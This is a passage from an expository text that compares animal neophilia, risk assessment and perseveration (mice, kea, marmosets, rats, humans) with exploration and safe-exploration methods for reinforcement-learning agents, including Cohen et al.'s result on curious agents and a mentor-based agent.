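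An animal can be both curious and afraid. Jacobson, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Wild elephants vary in their attraction to novelty*, point out that neophilia and neophobia aren't necessarily opposite ends of one scale. In an artificial agent, caution is therefore different from a low β, which means little interest in anything new. A cautious agent may be very interested in something new and still keep its distance, but for that it needs a separate estimate of how much harm the thing might do.

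### Approach, test, commit

Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, let 26 mice get used to an empty arena for two days and then put a new object in it. At first, all the mice approached nose first, with their tails pointing away from the object, and soon retreated. The researchers interpret this as risk assessment.

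Later that day, some mice began to let their tails come close to the object too, which the researchers took as a sign that they had stopped checking it and begun to engage with it. Other mice never let their tails near it. These differences were consistent, since the mice that spent the most time near the object on the first day usually did so on the second as well (a correlation of 0.87).

Mice that knew the object but didn't expect it in the arena also began cautiously, then quickly moved on to closer contact. So a familiar object in an unexpected place is enough to make mice cautious at first, but they stay cautious for longer if the object itself is unfamiliar.

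This is a sensible way to explore something that might be dangerous. The first visits are short and leave a way out, so the mouse risks little while it learns whether it can safely explore further. But the method works only if the mouse can detect the danger early, while it is still mild enough to survive.

### A dopamine signal that holds mice back

Dopamine neurons barely responded to useless novelty in the monkey experiment, but not all dopamine neurons behave alike. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (Menegas, Babayan and colleagues, 2017) compared dopamine activity in different parts of the striatum in mice. In the ventral striatum, dopamine fibres didn't respond to a new odour until the mice had learned that it predicted water. Fibres in the tail of the striatum, at the back, responded strongly to new odours from the start. This response faded over repeated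 trials, at a rate that depended on what the odour predicted.

The dopamine fibres in the tail of the striatum also responded to rewarding, unpleasant and neutral events, so these recordings alone don't show that the signal concerns danger. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Akiti and colleagues used a toxin to destroy the dopamine neurons that supply this region in 17 mice, and gave 17 others a harmless injection. The treated mice still approached a new object cautiously at first, but more of them went on to expose their tails to it, and they stayed longer on each visit. The signal therefore isn't necessary for risk assessment to begin, but it delays or prevents the closer contact that follows. Among mice with these neurons intact, those that released more dopamine near the object spent less time there.

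Akiti and colleagues explain this with a model in which the mouse first guesses how threatening the object is from how intense it seems, then corrects that guess through experience. As the mouse learns to associate approaching the object with the guessed threat, the threat it expects during the approach rises, then falls as nothing bad happens. If the expected threat exceeds the mouse's limit before it starts to fall, the mouse stops approaching and never learns that the object is harmless. A slightly higher initial guess can therefore make the mouse avoid the object permanently rather than hesitate for a while.

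A hungry animal has more to lose by avoiding a new object, since the object might be food. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (Kamath, Lodder and colleagues, 2025) found that hungry mice approached a new object about as often as well-fed ones, but stayed longer and exposed their tails for more of that time. They also released less dopamine in the tail of the striatum as they retreated. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine neurons each time a hungry mouse came near the object, the mouse spent less time there. Afterwards it ate as much as an untreated hungry mouse, so the stimulation made it more cautious without reducing its appetite.

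However, the signal may not reflect only threat. Dopamine in the same region also rose by the same amount each time mice found and ate familiar chocolate pellets.

### One model of bold and timid mice

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, fitted a different model to Akiti's 26 mice individually. They classed 12 as brave because these mice went on to make many confident visits and then lost some interest. Nine were timid and never made a confident visit. The other five became confident but didn't reduce their visits later.

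The model mouse is a Bayes-adaptive planner, so its plans account for how its beliefs will change as it learns. On each turn, it can stay in a safe "nest" or visit the object, either cautiously or confidently. It plans for the possibility that a predator will notice it at the object, although the real arena contained no predator. A confident visit earns more intrinsic reward but makes escape less likely if the predator notices the mouse.

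The intrinsic reward comes from a pool that shrinks while the mouse is at the object and slowly refills. The refilling explains why even timid mice returned now and then.

Opposing this attraction is the mouse's belief about danger. The chance that the predator has noticed the mouse by turn τ of a visit is

h_τ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θ_τ)

where each θ is the chance that the predator notices on that turn, if it hasn't already. The first turn carries no risk, and a visit can last up to four turns. The danger therefore rises the longer the mouse stays, which is why it retreats, and goes back to zero when it reaches the nest.

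The mouse doesn't know the θs, so it starts with a prior belief about each one. These priors determine how dangerous the mouse expects the object to be and how easily experience changes its mind. Suppose two mice both put θ₂ at 25 per cent. The first mouse's belief is as weak as if it came from four past visits, with the predator noticing on one, while the second's is as firm as if it came from 100 visits, with the predator noticing on 25. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate falls to 1/14, or about 7 per cent, and the second's to 25/110, or about 23 per cent.

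Safe short visits also make longer ones look safer. If both mice put θ₃ at 20 per cent, they initially expect a 40 per cent chance of being noticed by the third turn. After ten safe two-turn visits, this estimate falls to 26 per cent for the first mouse but only to 38 per cent for the second.

The other source of caution is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), with which the agent judges a choice by the average of its worst outcomes. The parameter α sets the share of outcomes that count. At α = 1 the agent considers all of them, and at α = 0.1 only the worst tenth.

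Suppose that visiting an object brings a gain of 1 nine times out of ten and a loss of 5 otherwise, and that staying away brings nothing. The average result of a visit is 0.4, so an agent with α = 1 goes. An agent with α = 0.5 considers only the worst half of the outcomes, which consists of the 10 per cent chance of losing 5 and a 40 per cent chance of gaining 1:

CVaR = (0.1 × −5 + 0.4 × 1)/0.5 = −0.2

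This agent stays away, and would visit only if α were above 0.6. Shen and Dayan apply the measure at every step of the mouse's plan instead of once to the final total.

In the fitted model, all three groups expected a similar danger on a visit's second turn, between 22 and 28 per cent on average, which explains why every mouse began cautiously. The brave mice had a higher α than the timid mice, expected little extra danger from staying longer and changed their beliefs easily. After some safe visits, they stayed longer and became confident. The timid mice firmly believed that the danger would rise steeply. Their pool of intrinsic reward ran down before they had learned that the object was safe, so they visited less and learned even more slowly. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. Their model predicts that even the timid mice would eventually become confident, though possibly after a very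 long time.

The data don't show that mice weigh the worst outcomes more heavily. Shen and Dayan could fit the behaviour just as well by fixing α at 1 for every mouse and varying only the beliefs about danger, but they couldn't do it by varying only α. In the example, an agent with α = 1 that put the chance of the loss at 20 per cent would also value the visit at −0.2, so a low α is hard to distinguish from a pessimistic belief. Another reason for doubt is that the fitted α was higher for mice that already knew the object than for even the brave mice that didn't. If α were a fixed trait, familiarity with an object shouldn't change it.

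The distinction matters for an artificial agent because experience can correct a belief. An agent that wrongly puts the loss at 20 per cent will start visiting once it learns that the true figure is 10 per cent, though it needs a source of evidence to learn this. An agent with α = 0.5 will stay away even if it knows the true figure.

### The kea and the lead nails

The kea is a large parrot from the hill country of New Zealand's South Island, known for its curiosity and boldness. It pulls apart and chews all kinds of things people own, including buildings. Old roofs in its range often have lead-headed nails and strips of lead sealing the joints.

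Reid, McInnes and colleagues (2011), in *Anthropogenic lead (Pb) exposure in populations of a wild parrot*, report blood samples from 88 wild kea. All 88 had been exposed to lead, but birds living near permanent settlements had far more of it:

| | Near settlements (55 birds) | Remote areas (33 birds) |
|---|---|---|
| Average blood lead | 1.70 μmol/L | 0.12 μmol/L |
| Above 0.97 μmol/L, which suggests poisoning in parrots | 64% | 0% |
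| Above 1.93 μmol/L, which is enough to diagnose it | 22% | 0% |

Lead also kills kea. The researchers found post-mortem records for 30 wild kea, 20 of which had been tested for lead, and 11 of those 20 had lead poisoning. The share among all kea deaths may be lower, because people are more likely to find dead birds near buildings, and vets may be more likely to test for lead when they suspect it. One young female in a mountain village became too uncoordinated to fly, stayed in full sun when kea normally look for shade, and died despite treatment.

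Kea have died in other ways that suggest curiosity. Some swallowed foam or rubber that blocked their digestive tracts, and others drowned in water tanks. Cyanide and chocolate have also killed kea.

The difference between settled and remote areas shows where kea get their lead, but not why they eat it. Reid and colleagues didn't test whether more curious birds had higher lead levels. People have often seen kea chewing the nails and lead strips, and the damage to roofs matches the marks of parrots' bills, which is the best evidence that curiosity plays a part. Near settlements, blood lead averaged 2.01 μmol/L in fledglings and 0.19 in adults, which fits with kea handling objects less as they grow up. However, the age groups were too small for a statistical test, and blood lead reflects only recent exposure, so the adults may have eaten lead when they were younger.

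Taste may matter too. Lead is soft and reportedly sweet, and captive parrots seem to like it. A kea might try its first nail out of curiosity and then return for the sweetness. In an artificial agent, these would be separate faults, because a sweet taste normally indicates food and is part of an animal's primary reward, the counterpart of r_task. If sweetness keeps the kea chewing, a weaker novelty drive would prevent some first bites but wouldn't stop a bird that already liked the taste.

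Some kea took in lead without exploring anything. Two nestlings from a settled area had lead levels of 1.58 and 2.05 μmol/L before they were old enough to visit a roof. The lead probably came from the egg or from food their parents brought. Birds in remote areas may also have swallowed lead shot while feeding on animals hunters had killed. So curiosity probably contributes to lead poisoning in kea, but the study can't show how much.

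### Hazards that give no early warning

Curiosity probably helps a parrot in the mountains, where food is scarce and scattered, because a young bird that pulls apart whatever it finds may discover food that a warier one would miss. The low lead levels in remote areas suggest that this habit does much less harm there than near settlements, where people have added objects that are just as interesting to the birds but can kill them.

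A cautious kea might still chew lead nails. If kea judge a new object by its intensity, as Akiti and colleagues think mice do, a small, motionless nail won't seem threatening. Trying a little first doesn't help either, because the first few bites taste good and have no obvious ill effects. When Reid and colleagues caught and sampled kea in the field, none showed obvious signs of poisoning, even those with lead levels high enough for a diagnosis.

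In Shen and Dayan's model, the danger drops to zero whenever the mouse returns to its nest. This is reasonable for a predator that loses track of its prey, but retreating between visits doesn't undo the harm from lead, which builds up in the liver, kidneys and bones. A kea that learned like the first mouse in the example would lower its estimate of the danger from 25 to 7 per cent over ten sessions of chewing, while the amount of lead in its body kept rising.

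The lead may also make the bird worse at learning. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which herring gull chicks exposed to lead had trouble learning where food was hidden and recognising their siblings and carers. A poisoned kea may therefore be less able to work out what is making it ill.

Farmland is also a human-made hazard, but elephants often get a warning there that a lead nail doesn't provide. Jacobson and colleagues hung cattle brushes and woven fire hoses from trees in Thailand, and found that wild elephants near farmland were more attracted to them than elephants deep inside a wildlife sanctuary. The study doesn't establish whether living near farms makes elephants more curious or whether curious elephants are more likely to go there. An elephant that enters a field usually meets lights, noise, firecrackers or an electric fence. These can frighten or hurt it without killing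 it, so it has a chance to learn which places to avoid. Conflicts over crops still kill both elephants and people.

### Why experience can't teach an agent about fatal mistakes

An agent normally learns from a harmful action by lowering its estimate of that action's value and behaving differently next time. After a fatal mistake, the agent can't act again, so even a perfect learning rule is useless.

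The survivors' experience is misleading too. Suppose each new object a bird investigates has a 5 per cent chance of killing it. If 100 birds each set out to investigate 50 objects, only about eight will survive, each with 50 safe results. A survivor that began by treating every risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would now estimate the risk at 1/52, or 1.9 per cent. It would underestimate the risk because any experience that could have corrected its estimate would have killed it.

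Timid mice have the opposite problem. They avoid the object, so they don't learn that it is safe. In both cases, what the animal does determines what it can learn, but the mouse can still correct its mistake if hunger or chance later brings it back to the object.

An animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it, so its knowledge of fatal dangers has to come from elsewhere. Akiti and colleagues suggest that this is why animals' brains treat intense new objects as threats in advance. Shen and Dayan add that a cautious animal can learn by watching a bolder one. An artificial agent can often learn from repeated fatal mistakes in a simulation that restarts after each one, but this helps only with the dangers that the simulation includes.

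Engineers can also make exploration safer by having the agent penalise variation in its rewards, judge each action by its worst plausible outcome, or avoid any action it probably can't undo. Avoiding such actions is similar to how a mouse keeps its escape route open.

However, aversion to bad outcomes can't replace knowledge of the danger. At a single step, CVaR can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most 1/α. If an agent thinks an object has a one in a million chance of destroying it, then with α = 0.1 it acts as though the chance were still only one in 100,000. If it sees no danger in chewing a lead nail, CVaR won't deter it at any α.

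### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that some agents can't avoid such dangers forever. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can always get back from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. They drop this assumption and consider agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate. Formally, as time passes,

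V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V^π(h) is the agent's expected reward from now on, and V*(h) is the highest expected reward any agent could have from the same position. Matching V*(h) is a modest standard, since an agent stuck at the bottom of a well meets it by doing the best it can there.

The theorem also assumes that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent can never reach a point where it stays close to the maximum possible reward forever. If it could, it might have no reason to explore further. The agents that researchers have already proved to be asymptotically optimal explore enough to be at risk even without this assumption. Under the theorem's conditions, the agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or become incapacitated. An agent is incapacitated when it no longer gets recurring opportunities to do anything with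 a real chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it met this definition.

The proof supposes that an agent has tried an action some number of times and then given it up. A second world could be identical to the real one except that one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell from what it has seen which world it is in. If it never tries the action again, it will fail to become optimal in the second world, which breaks the guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of tries, so the agent must keep trying every action, and every finite sequence of actions, for as long as the opportunity keeps coming up.

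One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, but an agent with this guarantee would eventually have to test it.

If each try has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, the agent has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 tries and about a one in 22,000 chance, at most, of surviving 10,000.

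Exploring less and less often doesn't solve the problem. If an agent tries something with probability 1/n on day n, the expected number of tries still grows without limit. Seeking information gain dealt well with random screens and the silent alarm, but it doesn't help here because it measures how much the agent can learn, not whether the agent will survive. Two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore this way, and the theorem applies to both.

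The theorem gives no timescale for destruction, which could take longer than any real agent would operate. It also doesn't apply to agents without the guarantee. An agent that maximises the reward it expects, given its beliefs, may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown time and then gives 1 forever, but the agent starts out believing there is a 50 per cent chance that this time will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the average reward the agent expects from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action fails at step 100, the agent becomes 99 per cent sure that it will never give a reward. Another try would then lower the expected average to 0.455 or less, so the agent gives up. It may be wrong and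 miss a better reward forever, but an agent that accepts that loss can also leave a dangerous action untried.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. It sometimes lets the mentor choose instead, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. The mentor could be a person or an existing agent that the designer trusts.

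Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The proof requires that Mentee start with a finite amount to learn, that its initial beliefs allow for the mentor's actual behavior, and that it not give increasing weight to the distant future. The guarantee is weaker than eventual optimality, since Mentee may never discover something better that its mentor wouldn't try.

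Mentee's test environment was a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee averaged more reward than its mentor and more than three agents guaranteed to become optimal eventually, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor for help on only about 7 per cent of steps.

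Mentee may still fall into a trap while acting on its own if it wrongly believes a course of action is good. The designer could instead have the mentor watch and veto dangerous actions, which would interfere less with an agent that was already doing well. But Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never take certain dangerous actions only because they are complicated or unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when the agent is about to take them. In that case, following the mentor is safer than relying on its veto.

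Both methods fail if the mentor does something dangerous without knowing it. The two kea nestlings with high lead levels had never explored a roof, so the lead may have come from food their parents gave them.

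## Perseveration and stimulus-bound responding

Timid mice avoided a harmless object because they never stayed near it long enough to learn that it was safe. Perseveration is stranger because every repetition gives the animal evidence against its choice. The animal may not learn from that evidence, or it may learn that the reward has gone but be unable to suppress the old response. The sight of a particular object may also trigger the response, regardless of what the animal has learned. These cases look the same to an observer, but a stronger drive to explore wouldn't help equally in all of them.

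### Switching the reward

The standard test is reversal learning. An animal chooses repeatedly between two stimuli, say a triangle and a circle, and only the triangle brings food. Once the animal reliably picks the triangle, the experimenter switches the reward to the circle without warning. In serial versions, the reward switches back and forth several times.

Hannah Clarke, Angela Roberts and colleagues at Cambridge used this test with marmosets, which are small monkeys. The marmosets touched shapes on a screen to earn banana milkshake. The researchers injected the prefrontal cortex with a toxin that destroys the fibres that release serotonin, a chemical messenger. *Cognitive inflexibility after prefrontal serotonin depletion* reports that the treated monkeys remembered a choice they had learned before surgery and learned new ones normally, but when the reward switched, they kept going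 back to the old stimulus.

The researchers looked at how each session's errors were distributed, because perseveration and guessing can both produce many errors. A monkey that picks the old stimulus on 32 of 40 trials is perseverating, while one that picks it on 20 has given up the old choice but not yet found the new one. In one experiment, monkeys that had lost about three-quarters of their orbitofrontal serotonin made far more errors than controls after the switch, and a larger share of those errors were perseverative.

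The monkeys could still adapt to some rule changes. In a test called attentional set shifting, each picture combines a shape with overlaid lines, and a monkey that has learned to choose by shape must switch to choosing by the lines. According to Oikonomidis, Santangelo and colleagues (2017), in *A dimensional approach to modeling symptoms of neuropsychiatric disorders*, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex disrupts reversals but not set shifting, while damage to the neighbouring ventrolateral prefrontal cortex does the opposite. Losing prefrontal serotonin also left set shifting intact. The test introduces all new pictures when the rule changes, so the monkeys could abandon an old way of choosing as long as the previously rewarded picture was no longer on the screen.

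### Why the monkeys go back

The monkeys might return to the triangle because they have learned to avoid the circle, which never used to earn a reward. An experimenter can check for this by replacing one of the shapes with an unfamiliar one. A monkey that avoids the circle should have trouble choosing it over a new shape, while a monkey that can't stop choosing the triangle should have trouble choosing a new shape over the triangle.

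*Cognitive inflexibility after prefrontal serotonin depletion is behaviorally and neurochemically specific* used a task designed to separate such explanations and found that the monkeys specifically failed to stop responding to the previously rewarded stimulus. Neither avoidance of the circle nor memories of earlier reversals explained the failure. Removing dopamine instead of serotonin from the orbitofrontal cortex had no effect on reversals.

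This still doesn't show whether the monkeys had learned that the triangle was no longer rewarded. They learned new pairs normally, so they weren't slow learners in general, but they may have been slow to learn from a missing reward. Suppose an animal updates its estimate Q of a stimulus's value by the rule used earlier, Q ← Q + α(r − Q), but with a separate learning rate for rewards smaller than expected. If the estimates for both stimuli start at zero, the animal doesn't use this second rate while learning that the triangle gives a reward of 1, so a fault in it would first appear at the reversal. The triangle's estimated value would then fall from 1 to below 0.1 after 11 unrewarded choices if the second rate were 0.2, but only after 114 if it were 0.02.

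The review *A Role for Serotonin in Modulating Opposing Drive and Brake Circuits* suggests that perseveration after serotonin loss may be a failure to learn that a stimulus no longer brings reward, or to act on that knowledge, perhaps because bad outcomes seem less bad.

Extinction, in which neither stimulus is rewarded any more, should help to test the slow-learning explanation. An animal that learns slowly from the absence of an expected reward should keep responding for a long time. *Differential contributions of dopamine and serotonin to orbitofrontal cortex function* (2008) reports this test and describes the responding of serotonin-depleted marmosets as stimulus-bound. Monkeys without orbitofrontal dopamine also kept responding without reward, although the paper attributes this to a more basic problem in learning about reward. Yet Kanen, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues (2021), in *Serotonin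 depletion impairs both Pavlovian and instrumental reversal learning in healthy humans*, cite marmoset work as showing that extinction was unimpaired after serotonin loss. Both descriptions could be right if the serotonin-depleted monkeys stopped responding about as quickly as controls but favoured the old stimulus until they stopped. That would count against slow learning. If they took longer to stop, slow learning remains a good explanation.

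Two other tests also suggest that the monkeys' attention was captured by what they could see. The 2008 experiment tested conditioned reinforcement, in which a cue rewards behaviour because it used to accompany food. The serotonin-depleted monkeys were stimulus-bound in this test too, and the paper concludes that orbitofrontal serotonin stops conspicuous but irrelevant stimuli from biasing choices. In a distractor test, the Cambridge group kept the rewarded shape the same and replaced only the irrelevant lines drawn over it. The depleted monkeys made somewhat more errors than controls before returning to 90 per cent correct, even though they had nothing new to learn.

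Some researchers describe the fault as "stimulus stickiness", a tendency to choose the same stimulus again regardless of the result. In the simplest version, an animal compares

score = Q + κ (if it chose this stimulus last time)

where κ is the size of the tendency. If κ is 0.5, the triangle keeps a score of at least 0.5 after Q has fallen to zero, and a circle that the animal still values at zero can't compete. The animal has learned everything it needs to know about the triangle and continues to choose it. *Computational psychopharmacology* reports that stickiness could explain some of the choices marmosets made after losing orbitofrontal serotonin, in a task where feedback was sometimes misleading. But most of the effect on learning fitted a weaker response to reward and punishment alike, and the effect of orbitofrontal depletion on performance was itself only a trend.

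The marmoset experiments therefore rule out general slowness and fear of the alternative. The animals probably kept responding to the old stimulus because it captured their attention, though slow learning from the absence of an expected reward is still possible.

### Do rats and people perseverate too?

In *Serotonergic Innervations of the Orbitofrontal and Medial-prefrontal Cortices are Differentially Involved*, Alsiö, Lehmann and colleagues (2020) gave rats a similar task, in which they touched one of two patterns with their noses to earn sugar pellets. The patterns changed sides at random, so a rat that persisted was repeating its choice of pattern rather than a movement to one side. Six rats that had lost orbitofrontal serotonin learned which pattern was rewarded first as well as nine controls did, but made more errors in both reversals. Some of the extra errors came on correction trials,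 which repeated the same layout until the rat chose correctly and which normally reveal perseveration.

Depleting serotonin across the whole brain gave a different result. In experiments by Alsiö and colleagues, rats depleted before training were slow to learn the original choice as well as the reversals. Rats depleted after training reversed as well as controls, even though their serotonin had fallen by more than 80 per cent on average across the brain. If orbitofrontal serotonin were simply necessary for reversals, these rats should have failed too. Losses elsewhere may have offset the orbitofrontal loss. The result may also reflect the small groups and the orbitofrontal loss itself, which was not statistically significant in this experiment.

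In another rat experiment, serotonin loss slowed reversals without clearly causing perseveration. Estrada-Reyes, Cervantes-Alfaro and colleagues (2024), in *Prefrontal serotonin depletion delays reversal learning and increases theta synchronization*, trained rats to find a hidden platform in a flooded T-shaped maze. The rats first had to swim to the arm opposite the one they had just visited, and later to the same arm. Rats that had lost about 75 per cent of their prefrontal serotonin learned the first rule normally. After the reversal, controls were choosing correctly 70 per cent of the time by days 15 and 16, while the depleted rats hadn't reached this level after 20 days. The groups differed only in those last days. If the depleted rats had been stuck on the old rule, they should have fallen behind early, when the controls were giving it up. They seem to have given up the old rule at a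 similar pace but then failed to master the new one. Each group had only four or five rats left by the end.

Kanen and colleagues lowered serotonin in some of their 69 volunteers with a drink that lacked tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin. The others had an ordinary version of the drink. All the volunteers learned which hand to respond with for each colour of frame on the screen. The colour assigned to each hand switched three times, after every 20 trials. Correct answers could trigger the sound of a slot machine paying out, and wrong ones could trigger a buzzer.

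After the second swap, people with less serotonin needed more trials to get four correct answers in a row, by a little over half a standard deviation, but only in the runs with the slot-machine sound. In one of these runs, they were also slower after the first swap. They weren't slower after the third swap in any run. Kanen and colleagues compare this to the marmosets, whose trouble in the original experiment also began with the second swap. But someone who keeps using the old hand can need as many trials as someone who guesses, so this measure can't show perseveration by itself.

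Their second experiment points to a different fault. Twenty-eight people saw two threatening faces, one of which sometimes came with a mild electric shock, while the researchers measured their sweating. When the shock moved to the other face, the people with less serotonin stopped reacting to the old danger, just as the others did, but they did not react more to the newly dangerous face than to the safe one. A marmoset with the same problem would quickly stop choosing the triangle but be slow to start choosing the circle. So serotonin helps several species adjust when outcomes change, but only the marmoset results show clearly that losing it makes an animal persist with the old choice.

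### Two different jobs for serotonin and dopamine

The orbitofrontal cortex sends signals to the striatum, which includes the caudate nucleus, where the roles of dopamine and serotonin are switched. *Dopamine, but not serotonin, regulates reversal learning in the marmoset caudate nucleus* found that marmosets without caudate dopamine learned new choices but were much worse at reversing them, while losing caudate serotonin had no such effect. The monkeys without caudate dopamine didn't perseverate. *Lesions of the medial striatum in monkeys produce perseverative impairments* found that destroying cells in either the medial striatum, which includes this part of the caudate, or the orbitofrontal cortex did cause perseveration.

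| What the marmosets lost | After the reward switched |
|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal serotonin | Kept returning to the old stimulus |
| Orbitofrontal dopamine | Normal |
| Caudate serotonin | Normal |
| Caudate dopamine | Many errors, but no special attachment to the old stimulus |
| Cells of the orbitofrontal cortex or medial striatum | Kept returning to the old stimulus |

The review *Subcortical Dopamine and Cognition in Schizophrenia* infers that dopamine in this part of the striatum is critical for learning the new choice after a reversal and then sticking to it, but not for the immediate adjustment. A monkey without this dopamine can stop choosing the triangle but doesn't settle on the circle. It would be odd to call this too little exploration, since the monkey is trying both.

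Researchers haven't settled which part of the striatum matters most. In *Selective Role of the Putamen in Serial Reversal Learning in the Marmoset*, Jackson, Horst and colleagues (2018) silenced the caudate and the neighbouring putamen separately in the same four marmosets. Silencing the putamen impaired reversal learning, but low doses of the silencing drug in the caudate improved it.

Too much dopamine also causes problems. Belskaya and colleagues put food in one arm of a T-shaped maze and gave rats six runs a day. All the normal rats learned the food's location and learned the new one when it moved to the other arm. Among rats without the dopamine transporter, 57.2 per cent learned the first location and 28.6 per cent the second. These percentages are very rough, since they correspond to four and two rats out of seven, although the experiment began with ten.

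The altered rats failed in different ways. One learned the first location and kept running to it after the food had gone. Others ran to either arm at random, whether or not they found food there. Normal rats paused at the start of the maze while they were learning, less as they improved, and longer again after the food moved. The altered rats hurried through the maze at about the same speed every time. They may have been too restless to use what they knew about it, and they also failed to settle down in a new box.

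In a separate test, the altered rats kept pressing a lever during a two-hour session in which it never produced food. Food may also have mattered less to them. Cinque, Zoratto and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Phenotyping of Dopamine Transporter Knockout Rats*, found that such rats responded less to sweet water and rich food, and chose rigidly between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. A rat that cares little about food has little reason to change arms when the food moves. Low interest in food can't be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't account for the continued lever pressing.

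### When an object sets off the behaviour

In reversal tasks, the old stimulus is always on the screen, so it is hard to tell whether an animal can't withhold a response or whether seeing the object triggers it. Experiments without rewards come closer to isolating the effect of seeing the object.

In *Functional Heterogeneity within the Primate Ventral Striatum for Motivational Regulation* (2025), Iwaoki, Hori and colleagues temporarily silenced parts of the ventral striatum in two macaques and filmed each one alone in a cage for an hour. Silencing the front part made them sit still with their heads down, while silencing the back part made them repeatedly pinch at the corners of the cage with their fingertips, which the researchers called checking.

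The monkeys kept returning to corners that had nothing new in them, so their checking wasn't curiosity, though it could look like it. The experiment had never rewarded checking, so it wasn't an old habit that had outlived its reward either. The monkeys also did a task in which they released a bar for one to eight drops of water, and a cue showed how many to expect. Monkeys normally make more mistakes when the reward is small, with an error rate roughly proportional to 1/R for a reward of R drops. Silencing either part of the ventral striatum changed neither how much the monkeys valued the water nor their drive to get it, so a normal appetite for reward doesn't protect an animal from repetitive behaviour. The monkeys didn't check when an experimenter was in view, either because they could withhold the behaviour in company or because a person was a stronger stimulus than the corner of a cage.

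Older experiments on rats show how much the objects at hand can matter. In the 1960s, Elliot Valenstein and colleagues passed a weak current through the hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger and thirst, while a rat had food, water and wood within reach. Depending on the rat, the current led to eating, drinking or gnawing. It would be natural to conclude that the electrode had found a centre for hunger in one rat and for thirst in another. But when the researchers took away a rat's favoured object and kept applying the same current, many rats took up a different activity. A rat that had eaten might begin to drink, and it often went on drinking after the food came back. The current seems to have made the rat ready to do something, and the objects in the cage helped to determine what. (Researchers called this behaviour "stimulus-bound" because it started and stopped with the current, which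 is not the sense the marmoset researchers have in mind.)

In 1983, the French neurologist François Lhermitte described something similar in people with frontal lobe damage. When he put a glass and a jug of water in front of them, they poured a drink. A patient handed spectacles put them on, and when Lhermitte offered a second pair, put those on over the first. The patients recognised the objects, and spectacles were already familiar to them.

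However, some of Lhermitte's patients said they thought he wanted them to use whatever he held out, so they may have misunderstood him rather than lost control of their behaviour. Tim Shallice and colleagues answered this objection in 1989 by describing a patient who picked up and used things lying on a table while he was supposed to be doing unrelated tests, although nobody had offered them to him.

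### The same faults in trained agents

An engineer can tell these causes apart more easily than a neuroscientist, because an agent's estimates are stored as numbers. Suppose an agent has learned to choose the triangle for a reward of 1, and the reward then moves to the circle.

The agent may be slow to learn of the change because of how it stores experience. Many agents train on random samples from a replay buffer, a record of their recent steps. If the buffer holds the last 10,000 trials and choosing the triangle was rewarded in all of them, then after 100 unrewarded trials, 99 per cent of the trials in the buffer are still rewarded ones. The agent needs 5,000 unrewarded trials to bring this down to half. With a buffer of 200 trials, it would need 100.

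An agent can also have a correct estimate and fail to act on it. In a common design called actor-critic, one part of the agent, the actor, chooses, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. After each choice, the log-odds of choosing the same option again change by

αδ(1 − p)

where δ is the reward minus the critic's estimate and p is the probability that the actor gave to the option it chose. Suppose the actor chooses the triangle 99.9 per cent of the time and α is 0.2 for both parts. Once the triangle stops paying, the critic's estimate drops almost to zero within about 20 trials. During those trials, the actor barely changes, because 1 − p is only 0.001. After that, δ is close to zero, so nothing pushes the actor away from the triangle at all.

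The critic now correctly values the triangle at nothing, and the agent continues to choose it. It recovers only through the rare trials on which it picks the circle by chance, about one in 1,000 at first. On average, it needs about 5,500 trials before it chooses the two equally often. This is the closest artificial match to an animal that has learned of the change and can't withhold its response, and it requires no damage, only a long run of success. (Language models can lose variety during training in a related way.)

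Early training can have the same effect. The slot-machine agents described earlier stayed with a bad arm because of a bonus. Even without a bonus, an actor-critic agent can get stuck on a mediocre source of reward if it finds that source first and starts choosing it almost every time before it has tried the others enough.

A curious agent may also lose the alternative altogether. Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues named this problem "detachment" in 2019, when they introduced Go-Explore, an algorithm for games with very rare rewards. For example, an agent might start between two long corridors and get a bonus for entering unfamiliar rooms. It explores half of the left corridor, happens to turn right on a later attempt, and follows the new bonuses to the end. The unexplored half of the left corridor now lies behind rooms that no longer give much bonus, and training on the right corridor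 may have overwritten what the network knew about getting back.

Go-Explore kept an archive of the places it had reached and the routes to them. It picked a promising place, returned there without exploring on the way, and then began to explore. Bonuses that restart in every episode, like those Malegaonkar and colleagues tested in 2026, reduce the problem in another way. They make the familiar half of the corridor rewarding again each time, though they don't help an agent whose network has forgotten the route.

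### Would a larger exploration bonus help?

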